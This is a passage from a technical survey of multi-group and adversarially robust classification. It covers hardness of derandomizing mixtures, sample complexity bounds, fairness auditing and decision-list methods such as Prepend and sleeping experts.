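Larsen and colleagues study this problem in multi-distribution learning, where there is no attacker. The simplest way to get a deterministic classifier is to draw one from the mixture and keep it. If the mixture's expected error is e on each of g distributions, the chance that the drawn classifier's error exceeds 2g·e on a given distribution is less than 1/(2g). So with probability at least 1/2, its error is at most 2g·e on all of them.

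That factor is 100 for 50 distributions, and a factor close to it can be unavoidable. In the earlier example, where each of 50 classifiers fails on one whole group, a classifier drawn from the mixture has a worst group error 50 times the mixture's. A majority vote works in this example because 49 of the 50 classifiers are right on each group.

However, Larsen and colleagues prove that no method with polynomial-time training and prediction can always return a deterministic classifier with a worst error of at most OPT_max + ε. The proof assumes a standard conjecture, that efficient randomized algorithms cannot solve every problem in the class NP. The result holds even if the ERM oracle is efficient, the learner knows all the distributions exactly, and the method may output any deterministic classifier, including votes and classifiers outside H.

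The proof uses a balancing problem called discrepancy minimization. Given an n × n table of zeros and ones, the task is to label each column + or − so that, in every row, the ones are split as evenly as possible between the two labels. Charikar, Newman and Nikolov showed in 2011 that it is NP-hard to distinguish two kinds of table. In the first, some labelling splits the ones in every row exactly in half. In the second, every labelling leaves some row where the number of ones in + columns and the number in − columns differ by at least c√n, for a fixed constant c.

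Larsen and colleagues turn each column into an input and each row into two distributions. Both distributions draw uniformly from the inputs with a one in that row, but the first always gives the label + and the second always gives −. A classifier that labels seven of a row's ten inputs + has an error of 30% on the first distribution and 70% on the second. If a row has m ones and its two counts differ by b, the higher of the two errors is

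1/2 + b/(2m)

H can label the inputs in every possible way, so OPT_max is 1/2 if an exact split exists. In the second kind of table, every classifier has a worst error of at least 1/2 + c/(2√n), since m is at most n. A learner that always came within some ε < c/(2√n) of OPT_max could therefore be used to tell the two kinds of table apart.

The same task is trivial for a mixture, because tossing a fair coin for the label gives an error of 50% on every distribution, whichever kind of table it is. The only difficulty is choosing fixed labels that balance all the rows at once.

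Learners that must return a member of H also need more examples than those that can return a mixture. Larsen and colleagues cite a lower bound by Zhang and colleagues on the order of dg/ε² for the former, compared with roughly (d + g)/ε² for the latter. It remained open whether the smaller number would be enough to learn a deterministic classifier outside H, given unlimited computing time.

### When the distributions agree on labels

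The hardness proof depends on distributions that give the same input different labels. Larsen and colleagues show that without such conflicts, an efficient algorithm can convert a mixture into a deterministic classifier whose worst error is at most OPT_max + ε. They call distributions label-consistent if the probability of each label, given the input, is the same in all of them. Labels may still be noisy, and some inputs may be much more common in one distribution than in another.

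Their method assumes a finite set of possible inputs and has three steps:

1. Train a mixture in the usual way, with half the allowed ε.
2. Draw new examples from each distribution. Wherever one label is clearly more common for an input, fix that label.
3. For every other input, independently draw one classifier from the mixture and fix the label it gives.

Suppose a distribution has 10,000 equally likely inputs, and the mixture is wrong on each with probability 10%. The third step makes a separate draw for each input, so the resulting classifier's error is close to 10%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. Because this deviation is so small, the classifier's error is very likely to be close to the mixture's on many distributions at once. If a single input made up a tenth of the distribution, one unlucky draw would add ten percentage points to the error. But such an input appears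 often in the new examples, so the second step finds its better label unless the two labels are almost equally likely, in which case the choice hardly matters.

The algorithm can make each choice at prediction time using a hash function, which computes a repeatable pseudo-random number from the input, so it doesn't have to store a separate choice for every possible input.

With ordinary error, groups within one population are always label-consistent, because the probability of a label given the input doesn't depend on the group. This consistency is not guaranteed for multi-robustness, because an attacker can turn inputs with different labels into the same altered input.

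Suppose, for example, that one group contains photographs of speed-limit signs for 30 from one town, and another contains photographs of signs for 50 from another town. The groups are disjoint, and every original photograph has a clear label. Once a mask hides the digits, a photograph from the first group may become identical to one from the second, but the correct labels are still "30" and "50" respectively.

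The hardness result therefore carries over to robust loss, although this is an inference from the work of Larsen and colleagues, not a theorem they state. Let z_1 to z_n be the inputs in their construction. For each row of the table and each column j with a one in that row, create two new original inputs, one labelled + and one labelled −, and let z_j be the only altered version of both. (U(x) need not contain x, just as the set of masked images does not contain the original image.) The + inputs from each row form one group and the − inputs form another, which gives 2n disjoint groups with at most 2n² inputs in total.

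A classifier's robust error on a row's + group is the fraction of that row's altered versions that it labels −, which equals its ordinary error on the corresponding distribution in the original proof. The ERM oracle is still easy to implement, because H allows every labelling of z_1 to z_n and the oracle can choose the heavier label for each z_i separately. An efficient algorithm that always returned a deterministic classifier with robust error at most OPT_max + ε on every group would therefore solve the balancing problem.

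This rules out β = 1 for an efficient deterministic method in the worst case, but it does not show that 2 is optimal. The best achievable worst-group error differs between the two kinds of table by a factor of only 1 + c/√n, which approaches 1 as the table grows, so an efficient algorithm with β = 1.1 would not contradict the result. Larsen and colleagues describe how to lower OPT_max by adding an easy input that every distribution returns most of the time, but this does not change the factor.

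The three-step method would not work against attacks even if no two images shared an altered version. It fixes each input's label in advance by an independent random draw, so the attacker can then search for a version with a wrong label. If an image has 100 versions and each has a 10% chance of getting a wrong label, the chance that at least one is wrong is more than 99.99%.

### Newer results for ordinary loss

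Several papers from 2026 remove randomness from predictors that must satisfy a condition on many groups, in settings without an attacker. Noarov and Roth remove it for multicalibration. A predictor that outputs probabilities is calibrated if, among the inputs where it predicts 70%, the outcome occurs 70% of the time, and likewise for every other value. It is multicalibrated if this also holds within every group. With polynomially many groups, the best randomized methods need about 1/ε³ examples, while earlier deterministic methods needed about 1/ε⁶. Noarov and Roth give a deterministic method that needs 1/ε³ examples, up to logarithmic factors.

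They first show that fixing the coin tosses can fail. Suppose two inputs are equally common, and the outcome is always 0 for the first and always 1 for the second. On the first, the predictor outputs 1/3 two times in three and 2/3 otherwise. On the second, it does the reverse. The outcome is then 1 a third of the time when the output is 1/3, and two thirds of the time when the output is 2/3, so the predictor is perfectly calibrated. But fixing one of the two values for each input gives a calibration error of at least 1/6.

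*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) adds that predicting the average output for each input (4/9 and 5/9) is even worse, with an error of 4/9. But a deterministic predictor that outputs 0 and 1 has no error. So the example shows that not every randomized predictor can be converted by fixing its choices, but it doesn't rule out learning a good deterministic one.

Common inputs cause the problem, as they do for Larsen and colleagues. Estimating the outcome directly for common inputs and fixing random choices for rare ones would not fully solve it at the target number of examples, because neither method covers inputs of intermediate probability. Ignoring constants and logarithms, direct estimation works for inputs with probability above ε, and fixing a random choice is safe for those with probability below ε³. For ε = 0.1, this leaves out inputs with probabilities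 between 0.1% and 10%.

Noarov and Roth cover this range by computing a confidence interval for each input's average outcome, which is narrow for common inputs and wide for rare ones. They then train a randomized predictor whose outputs must stay close to these intervals, so its outputs are less random on common inputs, where a single draw matters more. Finally, they divide the inputs into many small cells and make one random draw per cell, which also works when there are infinitely many possible inputs.

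Okoroafor (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle*, adapts this technique to classifiers and ordinary loss. Here the relevant quantity is the conditional loss gap, the difference between the expected losses of the two labels for a given input. Code the labels as +1 and −1, let Δ(x) be the expected loss of +1 minus that of −1, and let m(x) be the probability that the randomized predictor outputs +1 minus the probability that it outputs −1. Replacing this predictor with a deterministic classifier f changes the loss on group G by

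E[ 1(x ∈ G) · (Δ(x)/2) · (f(x) − m(x)) ]

If the two labels have expected losses of 45% and 55% for some input, choosing the worse one raises the expected loss by at most ten percentage points. Where a separate sample shows clearly that one label is better, Okoroafor's algorithm uses that label. Elsewhere it makes one random draw for each cell of inputs. This adds no oracle calls and needs the same amount of data up to logarithmic factors, but the inputs must have a computable order so that the algorithm can define the cells.

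Noarov and Roth explain why the hardness result of Larsen and colleagues does not apply to the setting they study. All the groups there belong to one joint distribution of inputs and outcomes, so each input has a single average outcome. This argument fails under attack because the classifier sees an altered version z instead of the original input. Robust loss also has no direct counterpart to Δ(x), because the loss a label at z adds depends on which original the attacker started from and on whether the classifier has already failed on another version of it.

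Determinism can also require more data without an attacker. Lu, Noarov and Roth (2026) study a weaker condition than multicalibration in *Calibrated Multiaccuracy*. The predictor must be calibrated overall, and its errors must be nearly uncorrelated with membership in each group. For a small family of groups, a randomized predictor needs about 1/ε^(5/2) examples and a deterministic one about 1/ε^(8/3), up to logarithmic factors. At ε = 0.01, that is roughly 100,000 examples versus 215,000. Their deterministic method may also take exponential time, whereas the randomized one is efficient.

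## From the training set to the population, and the problem of small groups

The guarantees for Algorithm 2 cover only its training images, but a classifier in use will be given new ones. Ahmadi and colleagues extend both guarantees to the population. The extended guarantees are weak for small groups and need enormous amounts of data, although much of this data requirement comes from the proof rather than the problem.

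### Covering every classifier and group at once

Suppose a group has 20 training images, and H contains 1,000 classifiers that each have a true robust error of 20% on the group. If their failures are independent, each classifier has a 1.2% chance of making no robust error on the 20 images, so about 12 of them will look perfect. A learner that picks one of these will get 0% robust error on the training images but 20% on the group as a whole. Having many groups causes the same problem, since a single classifier with a true robust error of 20% on each of 1,000 such groups will look perfect on about 12 of them.

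The remedy is to collect so much data that training figures are accurate for every classifier and every group simultaneously. It then doesn't matter how the learner used the data to make its choice. The proof works with the failure share, the share of all inputs that belong to a group and on which the classifier makes a robust error. With N pairs of a classifier and a group, Hoeffding's inequality implies that

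m = ln(2N/δ)/(2ε²)

examples bring all N failure shares within ε of their true values, with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 classifiers, 50 groups, ε = 0.01 and δ = 5%, this is about 72,500 examples.

When H is infinite, so is N. But many classifiers behave identically on any m examples, and only the number of distinct patterns matters. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, if m is at least d, a class of VC dimension d produces at most (em/d)^d patterns on m points, where e is about 2.718. Thresholds, for example, produce only 1,001 of the 2^1000 possible patterns on 1,000 points. The logarithm of the pattern count grows roughly as d ln m, so about d/ε² examples are enough, up to a logarithmic factor.

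### What attacks and groups add to the VC dimension

Lemma 4 of Ahmadi and colleagues applies this count to robust loss. Take m examples with k altered versions each. Which examples a classifier gets robustly wrong depends only on the labels it gives to the mk versions, and H can label those in at most (emk/d)^d ways. If robust loss could produce all 2^m patterns on the m examples, then

2^m ≤ (emk/d)^d

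This inequality fails once m exceeds a constant times d log k, so the VC dimension of robust loss is at most of order d log k. For d = 10, the inequality holds up to about m = 116 when k is 100 and about m = 190 when k is 10,000. *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance* (2022) uses the same argument with a slightly cruder count and gets d log(dk). The argument needs a finite k. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) points out that for infinite perturbation sets, the VC dimension of robust loss can be arbitrarily larger than that of H.

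Lemma 11 accounts for the groups. An example counts towards a group's failure share if it belongs to the group and the classifier fails on it. The number of patterns on a sample is therefore at most the number of failure patterns times the number of membership patterns. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so the combined VC dimension is at most that of the robust loss plus that of the group family, up to logarithmic factors.

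A family of g groups has VC dimension at most log₂ g, so 50 groups have VC dimension at most 5. The dimension can be far smaller than this bound, as with the 17,971 stretches of video. They have VC dimension 2, because any stretch that contains the first and last of three frames also contains the middle one.

### The two theorems

Write d for the VC dimension of H, d_G for that of the family, and P(G_j) for the share of the population in group G_j. Theorem 12 concerns the list that Algorithm 2 returns. With

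m = d ln²k/ε⁴ + (d_G + ln(1/δ))/ε²

training examples, up to constants and logarithmic factors, the list's average robust error on every group is at most

(1 + ε/P(G_j)) · (OPT_max + ε) + ε/P(G_j)

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here OPT_max is the optimum on the training data. Theorem 13 concerns the majority vote. With

m = d ln g ln²k/ε⁶ + (d_G + ln(1/δ))/ε²

examples, the vote's robust error on every group is at most

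(1 + ε/P(G_j)) · β(OPT_max + ε) + ε/P(G_j)

where β = 2.

The high powers of 1/ε arise because each vote includes many classifiers. A majority vote over N members of H can produce more patterns than a single member, and the VC dimension of such votes is of order dN ln N. In Theorem 12, each h_t is a vote over about ln k/ε² classifiers. Lemma 4 contributes another ln k and the estimation step another 1/ε², which gives d ln²k/ε⁴. The bound in Theorem 13 has an extra factor because its vote includes every classifier from about ln g/ε² such runs.

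The gap in the published proof for votes affects only β. If β is 4, the first product doubles, while the separate ε/P(G_j) term and the sample size stay the same. Theorem 12 holds as stated if h_t is the mixture instead of the vote. The mixture needs no more data than the vote, because its loss also depends only on the labels the same classifiers give to the altered versions.

Neither power of 1/ε seems necessary. The single loop described earlier makes only about (ln k + ln g)/ε² oracle calls, so a vote over its classifiers needs about d ln k (ln k + ln g)/ε⁴ examples. For one group, *Improved Generalization Bounds for Robust Learning* (Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour, 2018) bounds the error of mixtures of any length at once, which gives a rate of 1/ε² but with a factor of k ln k. Hanneke and Shaeiri used a robust oracle to remove the dependence on k for one group. The table compares the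 main terms, again without constants and further logarithms.

| Result | Main term | With d = 10, g = 50, k = 100, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem 13 (vote) | d ln g ln²k/ε⁶ | 830 million |
| Theorem 12 (list) | d ln²k/ε⁴ | 2.1 million |
| Vote from the single loop | d ln k (ln k + ln g)/ε⁴ | 3.9 million |
| Attias and colleagues (mixture, one group) | dk ln k/ε² | 460,000 |
| Hanneke and Shaeiri (one group, robust oracle) | d/ε² | 1,000 |

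### A group that makes up 1% of the population

Suppose a group makes up 1% of the population, OPT_max is 5% and ε is 0.001. Then ε/P(G_j) is 0.1, and Theorem 13 limits the vote's robust error on the group to

1.1 × 2 × 5.1% + 10% = 21.2%

Slightly more than half of this comes from the group's size. With β = 4, the limit would be 32%. The required sample grows with 1/ε⁶, which is 10^18 when ε = 0.001, before multiplying by d, ln g and ln²k. With ε = 0.1, the limit is 1,330%, so every classifier meets it. For this group, the limit is under 100% only if ε is below about 0.8%.

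The limit rises if 5% is the optimum for the population rather than for the training data. Ahmadi and colleagues show that if every group makes up at least a share γ of the sample, the training optimum is at most (1 + ε/γ) times the population optimum, plus ε/γ. In the example, the training optimum could be as high as 15.5%, which raises the limit to 44%. This second penalty is avoidable because it concerns only one fixed classifier, the best one for the population. A few tens of thousands of images from each of 50 groups would be enough to estimate that classifier's error to within a percentage point.

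The proof needs many examples for a small group because it estimates the failure share to within ε and then divides by the group's share of the population. For a group that makes up 1% of the population, an uncertainty of 0.1 percentage points in the failure share becomes 10 points in the group's error rate. But the group's members in a random sample are themselves a random sample of the group. For a finite family of g groups, we can therefore apply the VC bound to each group's members separately, with a failure probability of δ/g each. The number of examples needed then grows with 1/P(G_j) instead of its square.

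Theorem 13 also uses a single ε both for how close training comes to OPT_max and for how well the sample represents the population. Using separate values reduces the required sample size far more. Suppose training brings the vote's error on the group to at most 2 × (5% + 1%) = 12%, and the sample is large enough that new images add at most 9 points. The limit is again 21%. In the single loop, the length of the list scales with 1/0.01², or 10^4. The number of group members needed scales with 10^4/0.09², or about 1.2 million, and a random sample must be a hundred times larger to contain that many. The factor in the sample size therefore falls from 10^18 to about 10^8. This version is not a published theorem, but it follows from Lemma 4 and the analysis of the single loop. Multiplied by d and the logarithms, 10^8 is still far too many images for most purposes.

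Kearns and colleagues weight each group's disparity by the group's size, so they avoid dividing by that size, and about (d + d_G)/ε² examples are enough for all groups at once.

### The data needed without an attacker

In October 2026, Okoroafor determined, up to logarithmic factors, how much data the ordinary-loss version of the problem needs. That version compares each group's error with the optimum for that group, which is a stronger benchmark, but it multiplies the excess by the group's share of the population. Okoroafor's algorithm needs about (d_G + d_H)/ε² examples, where d_H is the VC dimension of H. Earlier oracle-based methods, which build decision lists, needed about 1/ε³.

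Under mild conditions on H and the family, a matching lower bound holds for every learner, even one with unlimited computing time. The d_H part is the classical lower bound for learning H with a single group containing everyone, so it also applies to multi-robustness with β = 1. For the d_G part, Okoroafor takes a classifier whose opposite is also in H and considers every way of using one inside a group and the other outside it. This step relies on each group having its own best classifier, so it doesn't show that multi-robustness needs data in proportion to d_G.

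Here too, removing the weighting by size means that small groups require many examples. Okoroafor's general algorithm needs about (d_G + d_H)/(γ²ε²) examples to bring the excess error within ε on every group that makes up at least a fraction γ of the population. With γ = 1% and ε = 0.1, 1/(γ²ε²) is a million, whereas 1/(γε²) is 10,000. For finite classes, an algorithm that goes through every group and classifier can achieve the 1/(γε²) dependence. It is an open question whether an efficient oracle-based method can do so for all classes of finite VC dimension.

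The ε is squared because the setting is agnostic. *Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk* (Ardeshir, Deng and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where each group has some perfect classifier in H, though not necessarily the same one. The error on a group with N training examples then falls roughly as 1/N, compared with 1/√N in the agnostic setting. For 400 examples, these rates are 1/400 and 1/20.

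### Families too large for one weight per group

Algorithm 2 stores a weight for every group and updates all of them in every round. Suppose the groups are all combinations of values of 30 yes-or-no attributes, where a combination may leave some attributes out. There are 3^30 of these, or about 2 × 10^14. This many groups is statistically manageable, because the VC dimension is at most 47 and the algorithm needs only about eight times as many outer rounds as it would for 50 groups. But no computer can update 2 × 10^14 weights in each round.

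Okoroafor replaces the stored weights with a pair oracle, which takes weighted data and returns the best pair of a group and a classifier. In each round, the algorithm adds random noise to the past results and calls the oracle to find pairs whose classifier would have done better than the learner on the group. To label an input, the learner randomly picks one of these pairs whose group contains the input and uses its classifier. The number of oracle calls grows with (d_G + d_H)²/ε⁴, regardless of the number of groups.

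This method has two drawbacks as a model for multi-robustness. It checks group membership at prediction time, which multi-robustness rules out. And the pair oracle is a strong assumption. Okoroafor proves that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can build it from one ERM oracle for groups and another for classifiers. The proof encodes the maximum-cut problem, which asks how to divide a network's nodes into two sets so that as many links as possible run between them. (A learner that never needs to solve the joint problem might still manage with separate oracles.)

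A large family is easier to handle if each input belongs to only a few groups and the algorithm can list them. If each input belongs to at most r groups, the groups' shares of the population add up to at most r, so at most r/γ groups can have a share of γ or more. For example, suppose each group consists of patients who have the same values for some subset of clinic, birth year and postcode. Each patient then belongs to eight groups, one for each subset, so at most 800 groups contain 1% of patients or more, however many postcodes there are. Okoroafor finds these larger groups from a sample and trains one classifier for each with an ordinary ERM oracle, which also reduces the dependence on group size to 1/γ. Algorithm 2 could likewise keep weights only for groups above some minimum size.

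### Auditing a finished classifier

Testing one finished classifier takes much less data than guaranteeing the result of training, because the auditor doesn't have to allow for every classifier the learner might have chosen. The auditor needs images that weren't used in training, and must replace them if the developers change the classifier in response to the results.

Suppose an auditor tests 200 images from a group, and the classifier makes a robust error on 12 of them. The estimated robust error is 6%, and an exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 10%. If a group has only 20 test images, even a perfect score is compatible with a true robust error of up to 14% at the same confidence level. To show that the robust error is below 10%, the auditor needs at least 29 images with no robust errors.

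If each of 50 groups gets its own 95% interval and the intervals' errors are independent, the chance that at least one interval misses the true value is 92%. The simplest correction divides the allowed 5% chance of a miss by the number of groups. By Hoeffding's inequality, the margin for 200 images per group then grows from 9.6 to 13.8 percentage points for 50 groups, and to about 21 points for a million. A margin of 3 points for 50 groups takes about 4,200 images from each. For a group that makes up 1% of the population, that means drawing about 420,000 random images, so it takes much less work to collect images from the group directly.

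This correction makes the bounds looser than necessary when groups overlap, because their errors then tend to rise and fall together. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) instead uses the bootstrap, which resamples the held-out data many times to estimate how much the groups' results vary together. The resulting bounds hold for all groups at once, with a probability that approaches the chosen level as the data grows. A version with rescaled bounds is usable for a much wider range of group sizes, but its bounds are slightly looser for the largest groups. It covers any measure that is 0 or 1 on each input, such as robust loss.

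*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) distinguishes two tasks, certifying that no group deviates from a target and flagging the groups that exceed a tolerance. In both, the classifier is presumed acceptable unless there is enough evidence against it. A group with 20 images will rarely provide that evidence, so a developer could pass by collecting little data. Requiring the upper end of each group's confidence interval to be below the limit reverses this incentive. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) reports experiments in which fairness measures based on hypothesis tests encouraged developers to gather more data.

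All this assumes that the auditor knows whether the classifier makes a robust error on each image. With 666 masked images per input, the auditor can check them all. With real patches, the auditor can only run an attack program, and if it fails, a better one might succeed. Hanneke and Shaeiri note that stronger or adaptive attacks broke many proposed defences. An attack's success rate gives only a lower bound on robust error, and an upper bound requires a certificate such as double masking. If an attack succeeds on 120 of 1,000 images and the defence certifies 700, the robust error on those images is between 12% and 30%. An attack tuned on common images may also be less effective on a rare group, which would make that group look safer than it is.

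An audit can check a fixed limit, but multi-robustness depends on OPT_max, which is unknown. Training with an exact ERM oracle gives a lower bound on OPT_max. Each classifier the oracle returns has a weighted error of at most OPT_max on the training data, so OPT_max is at least the highest of these errors. In the earlier example with u and v, this bound approaches 7.4%, while OPT_max is 9%. A vote with a highest group error of 12% on the training data would then be 2-multi-robust there, because 12% is less than twice 7.4%. Ordinary network training gives no such bound, because it may not find the minimum weighted error.

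### Why rich families are hard to audit

An auditor can't check every group separately when there are 2 × 10^14 combinations of attributes. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding a badly treated group in a rich family is equivalent to a learning problem, in which the auditor tries to predict the classifier's decisions from the protected attributes. Suppose a classifier gives a positive answer to half of all people, but to 80% of a group that makes up a fifth of the population. Everyone else then gets a positive answer 42.5% of the time. Predicting "positive" for members of the group and "negative" for everyone else is right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Conversely, if a rule in the family predicts the decisions better than guessing, then the people it picks out, or those it leaves out, get positive answers at an unusual rate.

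Weak agnostic learning means finding a rule that beats guessing whenever the family contains a good one. The hardness result mentioned earlier follows from the known hardness of this problem and also applies to groups defined by a cut-off on a weighted score. The result covers rates of positive answers and false positives, but it extends to robust error weighted by group size. If every correct label is "no" and U(x) contains only x, every robust error is a false positive, so an efficient auditor for robust error would also solve the problem that Kearns and colleagues proved hard.

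An auditor can split the held-out images in two and train an ordinary classifier on the first half to predict robust errors from the attributes. The second half then gives a confidence interval for the robust error of the group this classifier picks out. The interval needs no correction for the size of the family, because the auditor chose the group before looking at the second half. But the search may miss the worst group, so a low robust error in the chosen group doesn't give an upper bound on the highest group robust error, just as a failed attack doesn't prove that an image is robust.

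## Whether each group can be promised its own best result

A group's own optimum is the lowest error that any classifier in H achieves on that group alone. OPT_max, the limit that Ahmadi and colleagues use, is at least as high as every group's own optimum and often much higher. Research on multi-group learning provides methods that guarantee each group its own optimum for ordinary error, measured without an attack. Under attack, this guarantee is sometimes impossible, because two groups can each have a perfect classifier even though every predictor has high error on at least one of them.

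### The promise for ordinary error

Rothblum and Yona formalised the stronger promise. Write L_j(p) for the share of group G_j that a predictor p mislabels, with no attacker involved. The predictor must satisfy, for every group,

L_j(p) ≤ min over h in H of L_j(h) + ε

Different groups may have different best classifiers, so p usually has to come from outside H.

A single predictor can always achieve the best result for every group, even when groups overlap. Giving each input its most likely label minimises the error on every group, because that label doesn't depend on which group we consider. Learning this predictor may still be hard, since the learner doesn't know these labels.

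Other measures of performance don't have this property. Blum and Lykouris (2019), in *Advancing subgroup fairness via sleeping experts*, give an example with two overlapping groups where no predictor comes close to the best average of false positive and false negative rates for both groups, however much data there is. A missed positive raises this average more in a group with ten positives than in one with a thousand, so the best label for a shared input can differ between the groups.

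Rothblum and Yona turned this into a general criterion. They assume that each input, taken alone, has a unique best prediction. The promise is then possible for every H and every family of groups exactly when the best prediction for an input depends only on that input and the probabilities of its labels.

### Building a decision list

Tosh and Hsu (2021), in *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning*, keep the promise with an algorithm called Prepend. It builds a list in which each entry pairs a group with a classifier. To label an input, the predictor reads the list from the top and uses the classifier in the first entry whose group contains the input. If there is no such entry, it uses a default classifier. The algorithm has three steps:

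1. Find the classifier in H with the lowest error on all the data and make it the default.
2. Search for a group and a classifier in H whose error on that group is at least ε below the current list's error there. If there are several such pairs, take the one with the largest gap.
3. Put the pair at the top of the list and return to step 2. Stop when no such pair is left.

Suppose there are 300 images, of which 100 belong only to group A, 100 only to group B, and 100 to both. H contains three classifiers, which make these mistakes:

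| | A only | Both | B only | All images | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | 16 | 20 | 20 | 56 | 18% | 20% |
| a | 0 | 8 | 60 | 68 | 4% | 34% |
| b | 60 | 0 | 10 | 70 | 30% | 5% |

The per-group optima are 4% for A and 5% for B. The best single classifier for the worst group is c, with 20%. With ε set to 2 percentage points, Prepend runs as follows:

| List, from the top | A only | Both | B only | Group A | Group B |
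|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c for everything | 16 | 20 | 20 | 18% | 20% |
| b for B, then c | 16 | 0 | 10 | 8% | 5% |
| a for A, b for B, then c | 0 | 8 | 10 | 4% | 9% |
| b for B, a for A, b for B, then c | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0% | 5% |

The second addition improves A but partly undoes the repair of B, because classifier a makes eight mistakes on the shared images and b makes none. The third addition puts B's entry back on top, so the lower copy no longer has any effect. B now does at least as well as with its own best classifier, and A does better than with its own.

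The algorithm can't undo its own repairs forever. Each new entry changes predictions only inside its own group, where it reduces the number of mistakes, so the total always falls. Here each group has 200 images and each gap is at least 2 points, so each new entry removes at least four mistakes. The total starts at 56, so the algorithm can add at most 14 entries.

The search is necessary because, as Tosh and Hsu prove, the size of each group and each classifier's error on each group don't determine the right order. Suppose one classifier has an error of 25% on A and 50% on B, and another has 50% on A and 25% on B. The one that does better on images that belong to both groups should come first, but with these error rates it could be either.

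In general, Prepend needs about 1/ε³ training examples, so halving ε takes eight times as much data. A learner that knew in advance which single group mattered would need only four times as much.

### Sleeping experts

Blum and Lykouris had already given each group this guarantee for inputs that arrive one at a time. They use "sleeping experts", which are prediction rules that may abstain. Each pair of a group and a classifier has its own expert, which predicts only when the current input belongs to that group. In the example with 300 images, three experts predict on an image that is only in A, and all six predict on an image in both groups.

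The learner draws one of the awake experts at random, with probabilities that depend on their past performance, and follows its prediction. It then sees the correct label and updates those probabilities. Standard algorithms ensure that the learner does nearly as well as each expert on the inputs for which that expert is awake. After T_j members of group G_j have arrived, the learner's average error on them exceeds that of the group's best classifier by at most a constant times

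√(ln N/T_j)

where N is the number of experts. With 50 groups, 1,000 classifiers and 10,000 members of the group, this expression is about 3.3 percentage points.

Blum and Lykouris also interpret the result in terms of incentives. No group would gain much by leaving the system and using its own best classifier, but with the usual algorithms, a group may gain by hiding some of its classifiers from the system.

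Tosh and Hsu adapt the method to a fixed training set. They run the learner through half the data as if the examples were arriving one by one, and save its state after each example. They use the other half to estimate the group sizes, which determine how fast each expert's weight changes. For each prediction, the final predictor picks a saved state at random. The method needs only about 1/ε² examples, but its predictor is randomized, and it must keep a weight for every pair of a group and a classifier.

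### Multiaccuracy and multicalibration

Two related goals apply to predictors that output probabilities. Multiaccuracy requires the average prediction on each group to be close to the share of positive outcomes there. Multicalibration, described earlier, also requires this among members of that group who receive the same prediction. Neither goal by itself guarantees few mistakes. If half of a group's members are positive, predicting 50% for all of them satisfies both conditions on that group, even if some classifier in H labels every member correctly.

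The goals are still useful as tools. Kim and others showed that multiaccuracy on a suitably chosen family of groups limits the error on each original group. Tosh and Hsu point out that this limit is informative only when the group's optimal error is small, and that a better analysis of the same reduction would not fix this. Rothblum and Yona use a stronger condition called outcome indistinguishability, under which a set of tests can't distinguish real labels from labels drawn at random using the predicted probabilities. They include one test for each pair of a group and a classifier. Their method works for many kinds of loss, but Tosh and Hsu estimate that it needs about 1/ε⁸ examples.

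### Advances in 2026

Prepend chooses its groups by repeatedly using the same training data, so it may fit chance patterns in that data. *Shaky Prepend* (Zhang, Hsu and Balakrishnan, 2026) adds random noise to every comparison and to the threshold for adding an entry. The idea comes from differential privacy, a set of techniques for limiting how much any one record can affect a result. If no single example has much influence on the list, the list can't fit chance patterns very closely. The noise can be small because the privacy loss depends mainly on how many entries the algorithm adds, and hardly at all on how many comparisons it makes.

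With n training examples, the excess error then falls as n^(−2/5) instead of n^(−1/3). Halving it takes about 5.7 times as much data instead of eight. The guarantee for each group also depends on that group's own size, while Prepend's depends on the size of the smallest group as well. (Later in the year, Okoroafor reached the best possible factor of four with an oracle that searches over pairs of groups and classifiers.)

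Faster rates are possible when every group has a perfect classifier in H. Tosh and Hsu train one classifier per group and let the classifiers whose groups contain the input vote on its label. Each classifier is correct on its own group's training data, so every vote on that data is unanimous. Without perfect classifiers, voting can fail, as in an example with three groups where every such vote leaves some group's error rate more than 25 percentage points above its optimum.

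Ardeshir and colleagues extended the faster rate to infinite families of groups. Their method considers all functions that agree, on each group, with some classifier in H, and picks one that fits the training data. This collection can have infinite VC dimension. For example, if every input is its own group and H contains only "always yes" and "always no", the collection contains every possible labelling. The guarantee still holds because it concerns one group at a time, and within a group each function matches a classifier in H. But finding a function that fits is NP-hard, even with few groups and an efficient way to fit H itself. The difficulty comes from making the classifiers agree where groups overlap, which combining per-group classifiers with sleeping experts avoids.

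*A One-Inclusion Graph Approach to Multi-Group Learning* (Bergam, Deng and Hsu, 2026) improved the rate slightly. Its method uses a graph whose points are all the labellings of the training inputs and one new input that are consistent with the assumption. Two labellings are connected if they differ on exactly one input. If they differ on the new input, their training labels are the same, so the learner has to guess between them. A learner therefore amounts to a choice of direction for each connection, and it does well if few connections point away from the true labelling. The older single-group method limits how many connections can point away from any labelling, while the new method limits the number separately for each group.

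For a group fixed before the sample is drawn, the expected share of all inputs that are in the group and mislabeled is at most d/n, where d is the VC dimension of H on that group. With d = 10 and n = 10,000 examples, a group that makes up a tenth of the population has an expected error rate of at most 1% within the group. A guarantee for all groups at once has an extra term that falls as (log n)/n, and Bergam and colleagues prove that no learner can avoid such a term in general. This second guarantee is the relevant one when an attacker chooses which group to target after seeing the classifier.

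### When the attacker can change the group

Prepend and sleeping experts check which groups an input belongs to before labelling it. Ahmadi and colleagues acknowledge that the approach of Tosh and Hsu can handle robust loss, since it works for any loss that is an average over inputs. This is correct if the predictor knows the original input's groups, but under attack it receives an altered version and may have to work out the groups from that.

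Suppose the attacker can make the finished list from the example misread the groups of any image but can't change the predictions of a, b and c. For images in B only, the attacker makes the list treat them as "A only", so it uses a, which is wrong on 60 of them. For shared images, the attacker makes the list treat them as "neither group", so it uses c, which is wrong on 20. The robust error on B is then at least 80 out of 200, or 40%, compared with 5% before the attack. By the same reasoning, it is at least 40% on A. Using c for everything would give 18% and 20%, because c's predictions don't depend on the groups. So under this attack, a method designed to help each group does worse on both than plain ERM.

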